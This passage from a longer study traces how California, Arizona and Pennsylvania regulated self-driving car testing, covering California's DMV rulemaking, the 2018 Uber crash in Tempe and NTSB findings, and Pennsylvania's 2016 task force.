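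| Third-party driving test | Required in December 2015 | Replaced by the manufacturer's certificate and a summary of its testing | Commenters at two workshops | No common standard for passing or failing |
| Local permission for driverless tests | Required in September 2016; "coordination" in March 2017 | Written notice only | Manufacturers | The statute leaves approval to the DMV |
| Federal safety assessment | Copy required in March 2017 | Copy required only if the company has published one | Manufacturers | The federal government had made it voluntary |
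| Manufacturer's liability | Manufacturer responsible in March 2017; only for properly maintained cars in October | No clause | Developers, insurers, trial lawyers and consumer advocates, for different reasons | Existing law already covers fault |

### The disengagement report

In May 2013, NHTSA encouraged states to collect data on occasions when a test driver had to take over because of a system failure or limitation. California's DMV adopted the idea in its 2014 rules, which required annual disengagement reports. Google opposed the requirement, arguing that most disengagements are a routine part of testing and are of little use for judging safety.

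The dispute resumed in 2017, when the commenters included Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) answers the comments without naming who made them. One commenter complained that the reports had led to misleading media stories. Another predicted that companies would run fewer planned disengagement tests to avoid reporting a high number. A third suggested letting companies report what their cars had done well. In comments published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2017), a coalition of think tanks argued that the reports had nothing to do with safe operation and that requiring them exceeded the department's authority.

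The DMV kept the disengagement report, citing NHTSA's advice and saying the reports helped it understand the technology's limits and check whether manufacturers were fixing the causes of disengagements. But it gave way on the details. Its March 2017 draft asked companies to say whether each disengagement was safety-related or a planned test, and what type of incident the takeover had prevented. The department dropped the first question because it did not require reports of planned disengagements, and the second after commenters objected that it called for speculation. It also deleted the 2014 requirement to report how long a driver took to react after an alert, because this could be hard to measure when the driver had started the disengagement.

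That last reason is odd, because when the car alerts the driver, the reaction time can be measured, and it bears directly on PATH's point that safety depends on driver and vehicle together. The DMV could have kept the figure for those cases and dropped it for the others.

The definition of a disengagement mattered more than any of these details. It covered cases where the system detected a failure and cases where "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take immediate manual control. The rules left the company to decide whether safety had required the takeover. One commenter asked for a list of exceptions, including takeovers at the driver's discretion, as when another car approaches too quickly. The DMV replied that companies should report a system's inability to handle something like a construction zone but not a planned handover. It did not address discretionary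 takeovers.

Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 miles with identical software, and each company's safety driver takes over 20 times. The first company reports every takeover, or one per 500 miles. The second replays each event in simulation, finds that only two would have led to a collision, and reports those, or one per 5,000 miles. Both could defend their reading of the definition. The DMV received a summary of each reported event, but those summaries would not cover the second company's other 18 takeovers.

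Companies' expertise thus had a large effect on what the report meant but little on whether the DMV required it. Commenters on the other side, who wanted quarterly reports because the technology was changing fast, also failed to persuade the DMV, which thought annual reports properly balanced burden and benefit. The requirement lasted until California rewrote its rules in 2026.

### The driver and the third-party test

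California DMV's *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015) proposed cautious rules. They excluded cars that could operate with nobody aboard. Every car would need a licensed driver with a special DMV certificate, who would monitor the car at all times and be responsible for its traffic violations. A manufacturer would get only a three-year provisional permit, could lease its cars but not sell them, and would send the DMV monthly reports on their performance. The manufacturer would certify that its cars were safe, and an independent testing organization would then check that they could perform the main maneuvers of everyday driving.

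Here the DMV was using advice it had paid PATH for. In 2014 PATH had suggested that regulators could list minimum "behavioral competencies," the driving skills a car must have, and verify that manufacturers had tested for them, though it warned that these would be necessary but by no means sufficient. The DMV asked PATH to organize a peer review of the list by experts in industry and research. In July 2014 the DMV had already published a request to find organizations that might review the cars.

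Google said it was gravely disappointed. The draft would have kept its prototype, which had no steering wheel or pedals, off the market. Google's objection was self-interested but reasonable. The DMV explained that manufacturers needed more experience testing driverless cars on public roads before selling them, but its own 2014 rules required a driver in every test car, so companies could not get that experience in California. Cornwell had identified a similar circular problem in the mileage requirement of SB 1298.

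By March 2017 the department had reversed itself on driverless tests. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017), the California DMV wrote that it had considered prohibiting them but decided to allow them because the technology was developing rapidly and it wanted to begin testing cars that could give people mobility. Companies now had 23 permits to test with drivers, up from 11 at the end of 2015. The DMV had two years of disengagement reports, but these covered cars with safety drivers aboard and could not show whether the cars were ready to drive without them.

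The DMV faced other pressures in the same direction. Uber had pulled its test cars out of San Francisco in December 2016 rather than apply for a permit. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs* (2017), more than two dozen states had passed laws or issued executive orders on automated vehicles by October 2017. That same month, the governor signed a bill that replaced the 180-day wait Posner had obtained in 2012 with 30 days' notice after the DMV adopted its rules.

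The new rules still imposed requirements. A company testing without a driver had to certify that its cars met the definition of Level 4 or 5, keep a two-way link between each car and a trained remote operator, describe the conditions the cars could handle, and give the police a plan for dealing with them. A manufacturer applying to deploy had to submit a summary of its testing, including the miles driven, the methods used and any collisions.

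The DMV also dropped the third-party test. It had heard many comments at its workshops about how hard it would be to design a test that assured safety. It concluded that different testers would give inconsistent results because nobody could write passing criteria that all of them would use. PATH, the department's independent adviser, agreed with the companies on the technical problem. It had told the DMV in 2014 that performance standards and tests would take an effort "far beyond the scope" of PATH's project and of the DMV's schedule.

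They did not necessarily agree on the remedy. The DMV's driving test for people does not guarantee that a new driver will be safe. It only keeps out those who cannot manage basic maneuvers, which is about what PATH thought a list of competencies could do. The department rejected the test for self-driving cars because it could not guarantee safety, then accepted the manufacturer's own certificate, which has no common standard either. In 2017 a commenter asked again for performance benchmarks, checked by a third party. The DMV answered that the comment gave no guidance on how to set the benchmarks or who could check them, and that the department would have to take over NHTSA's role. Three years earlier, the DMV had itself asked the public who could do the checking.

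### Cities and federal guidance

City governments knew their own streets, so they could have an opinion about driverless tests there without understanding the software. The California DMV's September 2016 draft, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), made local permission a condition of driverless testing. Two weeks later, a coalition of think tanks welcomed most of the draft but objected, under the heading "Delineating Spheres of Authority," to one of the certificates it required. The R Street Institute published the coalition's letter as *Coalition provides comments on California's proposed regulations for autonomous vehicles* (2016).

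In March 2017 the DMV proposed a weaker rule, which would require manufacturers to notify local authorities and coordinate tests with them. It did so because local officials had complained of learning about tests only after they began. Manufacturers replied that coordinating with hundreds of local governments would be inefficient and slow. Others pointed out that the draft did not specify whom to notify or what coordination involved.

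The cities wanted the reverse. Twelve agencies and mayors' offices, including those of Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland, signed a joint letter, and several local commenters asked for the right to approve tests. The DMV refused them all with the same paragraph, citing the statute, which requires a manufacturer to get approval from "the department" and defines that as the DMV.

This answered the request for a veto, but it did not explain why the department also removed the coordination requirement, since a company can coordinate with a city without needing its consent. The department could have defined the ambiguous requirement, but it chose to remove it, as the manufacturers preferred. The cities did gain a more precise written notice, in which the company had to state which roads it would use, on which days and at what times, how many cars it would send, what conditions the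 cars could handle, and whom to call.

In September 2016 NHTSA published guidance with a 15-point safety assessment, and California's March 2017 draft required companies to send the DMV a copy of their letter responding to it. The DMV saw the letter as evidence of a robust testing process. In September 2017 NHTSA issued new guidance that made the assessment voluntary and said companies did not have to submit it. Within weeks the DMV changed its rule to require an assessment only from companies that had already made one public. Manufacturers had objected to the requirement, but the timing of the change and the DMV's stated reason for it suggest that the new federal guidance prompted it. Companies that wanted to remove the requirement would have done better to lobby NHTSA than the DMV.

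### The General Motors clause

Many manufacturers had said they should be held responsible if their technology caused an accident. The DMV held them to this in its March 2017 draft, which required a company testing driverless cars to certify that it would assume liability for any collision in which its car was at fault. A separate section, 228.28, covered the responsibility of drivers and manufacturers once cars were in public use.

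General Motors asked the DMV to narrow this responsibility. Paul Hemmersbaugh, who signed the company's comments and spoke for it at the public hearing in April, had previously been NHTSA's chief counsel. Two former heads of the agency also commented, David Strickland for a coalition of self-driving car companies and Mark Rosekind for the developer Zoox. Ron Medford, its former deputy head, spoke for Waymo. The DMV, with the equivalent of one or two people working on permits, was hearing from recent leaders of NHTSA about where state authority ended and federal authority began.

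The October 10, 2017 revision made the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 car responsible only if the car had been "maintained in compliance with the manufacturer's specifications" and any modifications that affected the automated driving also complied with them. The DMV explained that manufacturers should not be responsible when poor maintenance or other people's modifications might affect how the car drove.

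The wording went further than this explanation. The condition on modifications applied only to those affecting the automated system, but the condition on maintenance had no such limit. Suppose an owner misses a scheduled brake fluid change, and the next month the car's software fails to recognize a pedestrian. Even though the brakes had nothing to do with it, the manufacturer could argue that the clause no longer made it responsible because the car had not been maintained to its specifications. The manufacturer would also write those specifications and could make them as demanding as it liked.

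Consumer advocates, trial lawyers and insurers all opposed the clause, though trial lawyers and insurers are usually on opposite sides of a lawsuit. If the manufacturer escaped liability, an injured person's lawyer would have to pursue an owner who had not been driving, and the owner's insurer might have to pay. Groups of all three kinds had taken part in the spring, including Consumer Watchdog, Consumer Attorneys of California and the Personal Insurance Federation of California. The clause concerned who pays after a crash, which they understood at least as well as General Motors did, and they could judge it without knowing how a car recognizes pedestrians.

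On November 30, 2017, the DMV deleted section 228.28 and the matching certificate for driverless tests. *Driverless Vehicles Soon to Be a Reality on California's Roads* (2018), a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, quotes the department's explanation that existing law "provides well-established principles that assist in determining fault and apportioning liability."

The deletion removed a clause General Motors had asked for and left manufacturers worse off than under the October text. They were still better off than under the March draft, which would have made them explicitly promise to assume liability. Several comments in the spring had asked the DMV to delete section 228.28 altogether, and at least one argued that the section would restrict business models for self-driving cars. Another asked for protection from liability when third parties modified a car, which the carmakers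 had also sought, without success, in the 2012 fight over SB 1298. Both sides could accept ordinary liability law, and neither trusted the DMV to improve on it.

The department also had a legal reason to drop the section. By 2014 its officials had accepted that SB 1298 gave them no power to regulate who was at fault in a crash, and that this power belonged to the state's insurance commissioner. Commenters made the same point in 2017. It is hard to say how much the alliance influenced the decision and how much the department was acting on the limits of its authority. The timing suggests the alliance had some influence, since the department kept the section after hearing the legal objection in the spring and dropped it only after the October wording drew opposition from all sides.

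### Whose knowledge the DMV used

Industry may have won on technical requirements that nobody else could judge, such as the third-party test, and lost where its opponents had knowledge of their own, as with the General Motors clause, subject to the reservations above. The plan that companies had to write for police and other emergency workers may be another example of industry losing for this reason. One commenter called the plan too rigid and prescriptive, but the DMV kept it, explaining that law enforcement agencies had told it which elements were necessary.

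The cities do not fit this pattern, because they had their own knowledge and lost anyway. Some commenters on insurance were also unsuccessful. One reported that its lawyers had examined the policies of two companies that already held test permits, and had found no wording in the declarations or endorsements that covered the autonomous test vehicles. If this was right, the $5 million in coverage that the state relied on might not have existed. The DMV could have checked the claim by reading two documents in its files, but it replied by restating the statute's $5 million requirement. It gave much the same answer to people who thought the amount should rise with the size of the fleet.

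Industry also lost some disputes in which no one opposed it on technical grounds. Truck makers and developers wanted to test vehicles over 10,000 pounds, and Shladover agreed with them, but the DMV postponed the subject to a separate rulemaking. Some commenters wanted to charge passengers for rides in test cars with safety drivers. The DMV refused because it wanted safety, not money, to motivate the testing.

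The rules on crash data suggest a better explanation. SB 1298 requires 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the March 2017 draft added at least five seconds from after it. Commenters objected that the statute did not mention post-collision data, and the DMV deleted the addition to conform to the statute. When someone proposed recording 90 seconds before a crash, the department answered that it had "been advised" that even 30 seconds was a large amount of data and a challenge to store, but did not say by whom. The statutory minimum did not prevent the DMV from requiring more, and the statute also directed it to add any requirements it found necessary for safety.

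The DMV's draft also required that investigators be able to extract the data with a commercially available tool. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, which mentions only "an external device," and that the technology was years away from such standardization. The DMV kept the requirement, however, because federal rules for ordinary crash recorders already included a similar one.

Whether the DMV resisted companies' objections seems to have depended on whether somebody else had already written a requirement it could adopt. NHTSA had recommended disengagement reports, federal rules covered the extraction tool, and the police had supplied the elements of their plan. In each case the DMV held firm. When it would have had to set its own standard, for a driving test or for the amount of data a car should store, it gave way or fell back on the statute's minimum. The safety assessment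 requirement also depended on NHTSA, and it was dropped as soon as NHTSA changed its mind.

PATH could tell the department whether a company's technical claim was plausible, and it seems to have done that well. But it had also told the DMV in 2014 that the standards did not exist and that writing them was beyond the project. The companies therefore did not have to persuade the department of this and only had to ask, at each stage, what standard they would have to meet.

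## Arizona, Uber and the fatal crash in Tempe, 2015 to 2019

California's DMV spent years looking for standards it could hold companies to, but Arizona avoided that difficulty by requiring almost nothing of them. On August 25, 2015, Governor Doug Ducey, a Republican in his first year in office, signed Executive Order 2015-09, which told state agencies to support the testing and operation of self-driving cars on public roads. The order did not require companies to tell the state that they were testing.

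### The 2015 order and its committee

The order's main condition was that a licensed driver employed or authorized by the company had to monitor and operate the vehicle, according to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, later pointed out in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that this person did not have to be inside the vehicle, so the order already allowed cars with nobody aboard. The order required no application or reports.

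The Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) could add rules if it found them necessary, but at the end of 2019 it still had no specific requirements for tests with an operator in the car. Phoenix New Times, a weekly newspaper, quoted Kevin Biesty, ADOT's deputy director for policy, as saying that a test car only had to be registered and insured "just like anybody else." Arizona law had not prohibited testing before the order, so the order served mainly to invite it.

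The order also created a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee. Ducey did not appoint its members until March 2016, almost seven months later. He called them a team of transportation, public safety and policy experts, according to Sonoran News' *Governor Doug Ducey appoints Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee* (2016). They came from ADOT, the state insurance department, the governor's office and the University of Arizona. Despite its name, the committee's task was to advise public agencies on how best to advance testing. ADOT's *Self-Driving Vehicles Oversight Committee to hold its first meeting* (2016) announced a public session for August 15, almost a year after the order. Phoenix New Times found records of one or perhaps two meetings and reported that the committee did little else.

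The committee could have served Arizona as PATH served California. It had a university member, and its insurance member could have examined the policies that covered test cars. Instead, the head of the insurance department told the *New York Times* that he would wait for the insurance industry to guide regulators on liability. Uber had announced a research partnership with the university's College of Optical Sciences in August 2015, the month Ducey signed the order. The partnership matters less because the committee produced no advice for it to influence.

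### Uber and the governor's office

Ducey helped Uber before it had any self-driving cars in Arizona. ABC15's *Emails detail close relationship between Governor Ducey and Uber* describes how, in his earliest days as governor, he ordered a state agency to stop citing Uber's drivers under the taxi laws. He then pushed through a law legalizing ride-hailing, which his Republican predecessor had vetoed the year before.

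Uber's closeness to the governor's office became a scandal in March 2018, when the *Guardian* and local television stations reported on emails between the company and Ducey's staff, which they had obtained through public records requests. In August 2016 an Uber executive wrote to the governor's deputy chief of staff, "Starting this weekend, we'll start testing some self-driving functionality," and added that safety drivers would be at the wheel, according to 12 News, a Phoenix station. The governor's office later said that the email came four days after an August 15 newspaper article. Uber therefore gave the governor's staff a few days' notice at most, in the same week that the state's advisory committee first met, on August 15.

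The emails also record favors. Ducey's staff set up meetings for Uber and helped its executives reach Phoenix officials while the company was trying to get a ban at the city's airport lifted. The governor's office tweeted a message Uber had suggested about its food delivery service. Uber invited one of Ducey's senior aides to work from its offices when the aide was in San Francisco.

Ducey's office denied that any testing had been secret. His spokesman, Patrick Ptak, called the allegation "100 percent false" and pointed out that the executive order had been public for a year. The August 15 article had said that companies were already testing self-driving cars on Arizona roads. That fairly answers the charge of secrecy, but the passage the office quoted did not mention Uber. People in Arizona could have known that such tests were legal and happening without knowing that Uber was about to start.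 Arizona did not require companies to give notice, so Uber broke no rule by not announcing its tests. It told the governor's staff as a courtesy, and nobody else in the state had a right to that information.

In December 2016 Uber put its cars on the streets of San Francisco without the testing permit that California required, and California's DMV revoked their registrations. Fortune (2016) reported that the next day the company loaded its modified Volvos onto a truck for Arizona and said it was excited to have Governor Ducey's support. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Did Governor allow Uber to test self-driving cars in secret?*, Ducey greeted the cars at the state capitol with the words "California may not want you." ADOT's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) listed the absence of special permits and licensing among the reasons the state was ideal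 for companies like Uber.

Uber's influence on the order itself is hard to trace. A governor does not have to publish a draft of an executive order or take comments on it, so there is no earlier text to compare with the final one. ABC15's account of the emails does not mention any request from Uber for particular wording. Ducey also had his own reasons to support self-driving cars, which he saw as a chance to give Arizona an economic advantage, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. The emails are good evidence that Uber had easy access to the governor's office and that his staff wanted the company to succeed, but weak evidence that it chose the terms of the order.

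On March 1, 2018, Ducey signed a second order, 2018-04, which set conditions for cars with no person on board. A company testing such cars had to send ADOT a written statement that the cars complied with federal standards or had an exemption, met the requirements for registration, licensing and insurance, and could reach a "minimal risk condition" if the automated system failed. The Arizona Daily Star explained that this could mean pulling over and shutting down. Police could cite the company itself for a traffic violation. ADOT had no process for checking whether the statements were true.

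The new order set light requirements for empty cars. Cars with an operator inside needed no statement and only had to obey existing laws and policies. This included cars like Uber's, which relied on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Uber never filed a statement or an application with ADOT.

### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, March 18, 2018, one of Uber's Volvos struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. She was about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, and toxicologists later found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that strongly suggested impairment. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and its operator had not intervened.

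Uber's software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It put each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other." It predicted each object's path from the object's previous positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. When an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

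Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
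| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it was too late to do so, and the software detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as one in which avoiding a crash would require braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or increasing the braking faster than 5 meters per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, a feature Uber called action suppression. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it expected the operator to take over if the danger was real. The car did not alert the operator when this delay began.

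After that second, the car was designed to brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the crash less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Because of the limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 meters per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds were left. A rough calculation from its recorded speeds suggests that it would have hit her at about 35 mph even if it had started braking immediately. Uber later raised the limit to 20 meters per second cubed. With that setting and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

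### What Uber had switched off, and who was watching

The Volvo came from the factory with forward-collision warning and automatic braking systems, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber had set them to switch off whenever its own software was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own systems working, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency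 of its radars and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. By December 2018, Uber's and Volvo's systems were running together.

Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Until the fall of 2017, one person sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and another sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel, with a tablet that made the recording simpler. It told investigators that the change allowed it to run more cars.

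The operator on March 18 had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her phone was streaming a television show for the entire trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

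Uber had a camera pointed at the operator and prohibited phone use. Its managers said that they spot-checked the videos, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, but they could not document how often. Even with these infrequent checks, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, which suggests that many more were doing it. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

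Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people, but it had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also acted as safety manager.

### What an application would have brought out

An informed reviewer could have learned some of these facts by asking. A form that asked which of the car's original safety systems the company had disabled, and what replaced them, would have revealed that Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking. A question about how many people would be in each car would have revealed the switch to a single operator, provided that the state also required companies to report changes after approval. A reviewer would not need to understand machine learning to see why these answers matter. A requirement to submit a safety plan would have forced Uber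 to write one.

Supervision would have been harder to judge, because Uber's program looked careful on paper. Operators trained for at least three weeks, including closed-course practice with motorized dummies that simulated pedestrians. They had to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and could be fired for breaking the phone rule. A reviewer could have found the weakness only by asking for the records of the video checks or watching some of the videos. Crash records would have been misleading. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car, usually from behind.

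The software's flaws would have been the hardest to find. A reviewer could have asked whether the software expected people to cross the road outside crosswalks, since Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely saw people do this. But probably only an engineer with access to the design would have discovered that the software discarded an object's history when its classification changed, and seen how that could combine with the one-second delay.

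California provides a partial check on these guesses. Uber had a California permit by the time of the crash and was testing in San Francisco, and all its Volvos of this model ran the same software. California's application process, which concentrated on training and drivers' records, therefore did not keep this software off public roads there. A permit requirement alone might not have saved Herzberg, and the quality of the review matters more than whether a state requires a permit.

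The most useful knowledge was already public. For decades psychologists have studied automation complacency, people's tendency to watch a machine less carefully the more reliably it works. The NTSB had cited overreliance on automation in its 2017 report on a fatal Tesla crash in Florida. Uber knew far more than Arizona about its own software, but it seems to have known less about the people supervising that software than researchers had already published. Even without robotics engineers, a state with a human factors specialist could have told Uber something useful.

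### What the NTSB asked of Arizona

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. The last contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and ADOT's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing". In a separate finding, the NTSB faulted Arizona for having no safety-focused process for approving tests before the crash and for not developing one afterward. At the hearing, board member Jennifer Homendy called the lack of regulation a "major failing" by the federal government and by Arizona, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

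The NTSB recommended that Arizona require each developer to apply before testing, with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators. It also recommended that the state set up a group of experts to evaluate the applications before it grants permits. The second recommendation went further than California's practice and addressed the weakness that Uber's California permit had exposed.

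On March 26, 2018, eight days after the crash, Ducey told ADOT to suspend Uber's testing, citing "disturbing" video of it. Uber had already stopped testing everywhere the day after the crash. In October 2018 Ducey signed a third order, creating an Institute for Automated Mobility to do research and recommend policy, led by representatives of the state's commerce and transportation agencies and its universities. Neither step changed what a company had to do before testing with an operator aboard, so in November 2019 any other developer could still test in Arizona the way Uber had.

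The NTSB can only make recommendations, and Arizona does not appear to have followed the two it received. In a letter to NHTSA, NTSB (2021) listed both as awaiting a response more than a year after it had issued them. In 2021, the Arizona legislature also wrote much of the March 2018 order into law, according to ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. NTSB's web page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which notes closures as late as September 2024, does not mark either Arizona recommendation as closed. It does list the recommendation that Uber finish building a safety management system as closed.

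### Access, investment and blame

Arizona's defenders can reasonably argue that Uber was at fault, and that the state left safety to the companies and punished the one that failed. State law already prohibited watching video while driving, and Uber's own rules prohibited using a phone. Other developers worked under the same orders. VentureBeat reported that Intel, Waymo, Ford and General Motors' Cruise all set up operations in Arizona in 2016. None of their test cars had killed anyone there by the time the NTSB finished its investigation. Biesty (2018) said in a presentation on the lessons learned that the state had used "the authorities we already had" and had been willing to challenge the status quo.

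The other companies' fleets had driven far too few miles for the absence of a death to show much. The argument also depends on companies knowing how to test safely. In the model of an interested expert advising a regulator, letting the developer decide works well when its interests are close to the public's and it knows the right answer. Uber wanted to run more cars with fewer people, and had nobody whose only job was to assess the risk. Police and courts could enforce the state's ban on watching video only after someone had broken it, while a second person in the car, or an alarm that sounded when the operator looked away, could have prevented the crash. Uber adopted both after Herzberg's death.

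Political access and the hope of investment explain Arizona's policy better than expertise or capture. Expertise had little to do with the policy, which contained almost nothing that an expert was needed to write. Information capture does not fit, since Uber had no need to overwhelm officials with technical detail. Cultural capture fits somewhat better, given the friendly contacts between Uber and Ducey's staff, though Ducey's sympathy for the company seems to have come first. By the standards of Carpenter and Moss, the case for capture fails because there is no baseline. Arizona had no testing rule for Uber to weaken, and no document shows that the company asked the state not to write one. Even if Ducey had understood the software perfectly, he would still have had a reason to welcome a company that California had just turned away.

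It is less clear that Arizona had to give up oversight to get the investment. Uber employed 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe, but it closed the center in May 2018. By then it had gone back to San Francisco and accepted California's permit. By January 2019, 62 companies held permits to test in California with a driver.

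## Pennsylvania's task force and the laws that followed, 2016 to 2026

Uber and General Motors sat on the task force that drafted Pennsylvania's policy for testing self-driving cars in 2016. In March 2017 both companies asked the legislature to change the bill that would have given the policy legal force, and Uber complained that the bill put up barriers without making anyone safer. The bill failed, and five years later Pennsylvania passed a law much closer to what the industry had wanted.

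### The task force of 2016

Pennsylvania's vehicle code required a licensed driver but did not require the driver to do anything, according to WHYY's *As PennDOT prepares for driverless vehicles, other state agencies stall*, so companies and universities could test on ordinary roads without telling the state. The Pennsylvania Department of Transportation (PennDOT) wanted some control over the tests. It also wanted to allow cars with no driver, which the code did not permit.

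Leslie Richards, the state's transportation secretary, announced the task force on June 1, 2016, along with a bill to let companies test self-driving cars if they applied and showed $5 million in liability insurance. The same day, Raj Rajkumar, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, gave officials and reporters rides in the university's self-driving Cadillac. According to Insurance Journal, the car kept to the speed limit and slowed for a group of runners, but Rajkumar took over when it came to a double-parked tour bus. He said he was confident the car could have passed the bus, but he did not want to try with reporters aboard.

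Kurt Myers, a PennDOT deputy secretary, and Roger Cohen, its policy director, chaired the task force. *SB 427 Testimony* (Myers, 2017) lists the other members. The state police, the insurance and economic development departments, the Turnpike Commission and the Public Utility Commission represented the state. The rest came from the Federal Highway Administration, Pittsburgh's city council, the motorists' association AAA, SAE, two trucking associations, the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon, General Motors and Uber. The executive directors of the legislature's transportation committees also participated actively, so the staff who would handle the bill heard the companies' views directly.

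Neither Myers nor WHYY lists a union, a disability group or an insurance company among the original members. The state had nearly 77,000 heavy-truck drivers, and the trucking associations represented their employers. The Department of Labor and Industry, which runs job training and unemployment claims, had no seat either. Its spokeswoman told WHYY that it expected to join "when the time is right" and had no plans to study how self-driving vehicles would affect employment.

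### Carnegie Mellon as adviser and tester

Uber had come to Pittsburgh largely for Carnegie Mellon's engineers. It announced a partnership with the university's robotics engineering center in February 2015, opened its own development center in the city, and hired away a few dozen researchers. In September 2016, while the task force was still working, it began offering the public rides in its self-driving cars.

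Rajkumar, who represented the university on the task force, described its other connections to legislators in *HAV Systems and Robotics Engineering* (Rajkumar, 2017). The university had worked with General Motors' research division for 17 years. The car parts supplier Delphi had bought a self-driving software company that Rajkumar had founded. Ford had just announced an investment of up to $1 billion in Argo AI, a Pittsburgh company with founders from Carnegie Mellon. Few people in the state had as much knowledge of self-driving cars or as many ties to the companies building them.

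PATH, the Berkeley program that advised California's DMV, also had industry sponsors, but it worked under a contract with the DMV. Carnegie Mellon had been testing its Cadillac on Pennsylvania's roads since 2011, so any permit rule would apply to the university itself. Rajkumar asked legislators to at least preserve the right to test with a licensed operator in the driver's seat.

He was more cautious about the state of the technology than the companies were. He told legislators that weather, road conditions and city traffic could overwhelm existing self-driving cars, and he wanted rules that the state could tighten if crashes were more frequent than expected. He thought widespread use was about ten years away, while Ford and BMW were promising driverless cars by 2021 and Nissan by 2020. Cohen, the PennDOT co-chair, called such promises ambitious but said he had learned not to discount some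 of them.

Rajkumar also warned that if Pennsylvania made testing onerous, it would lose the jobs to California, Nevada or Michigan. The university, like the companies, stood to benefit from that argument, so his technical judgments deserved more trust than his view of how welcoming the state should be.

### What the task force recommended

PennDOT published the recommendations in December 2016. PennDOT lists eight:

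- Companies would submit testing proposals and sign contracts attesting that their vehicles met federal and state safety standards and PennDOT's policies.
- They would notify PennDOT before running a car in fully self-driving mode with no operator.
- PennDOT and the Turnpike Commission could temporarily close routes to the tests, and cities could ask PennDOT to do so on local roads. Every other road would be open.
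- A platoon, a group of vehicles that travel close together with electronically coordinated speeds, could have two commercial or three passenger vehicles. A company could ask for more, and PennDOT could then require a safety demonstration.
- Test vehicles would record data for crash investigations, and PennDOT would have access to it.
- Companies would certify that they had cybersecurity protections.
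- PennDOT would collect total miles, hours of operation and fleet sizes, and could ask for other information, including the economic impact of the tests.
- PennDOT and the state police would report to the legislature every year.

According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *State unveils guidelines for self-driving cars*, a proposal would describe the area, types of road, speeds and weather in which the vehicle could operate. PennDOT could suspend or cancel the contract, which would require proof of $5 million in insurance. Police would have to be able to shut a vehicle down, and PennDOT could demand a demonstration before allowing a car without a steering wheel or a driver.

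The recommendations relied heavily on companies' own descriptions and attestations. They did not set a driving performance standard or require reports on how often safety drivers took over. Still, every obligation they placed on testers went beyond existing law. If the companies on the task force had wanted only to keep testing as they were, they would have done better with no policy. They stood to gain a legal route to testing without a driver.

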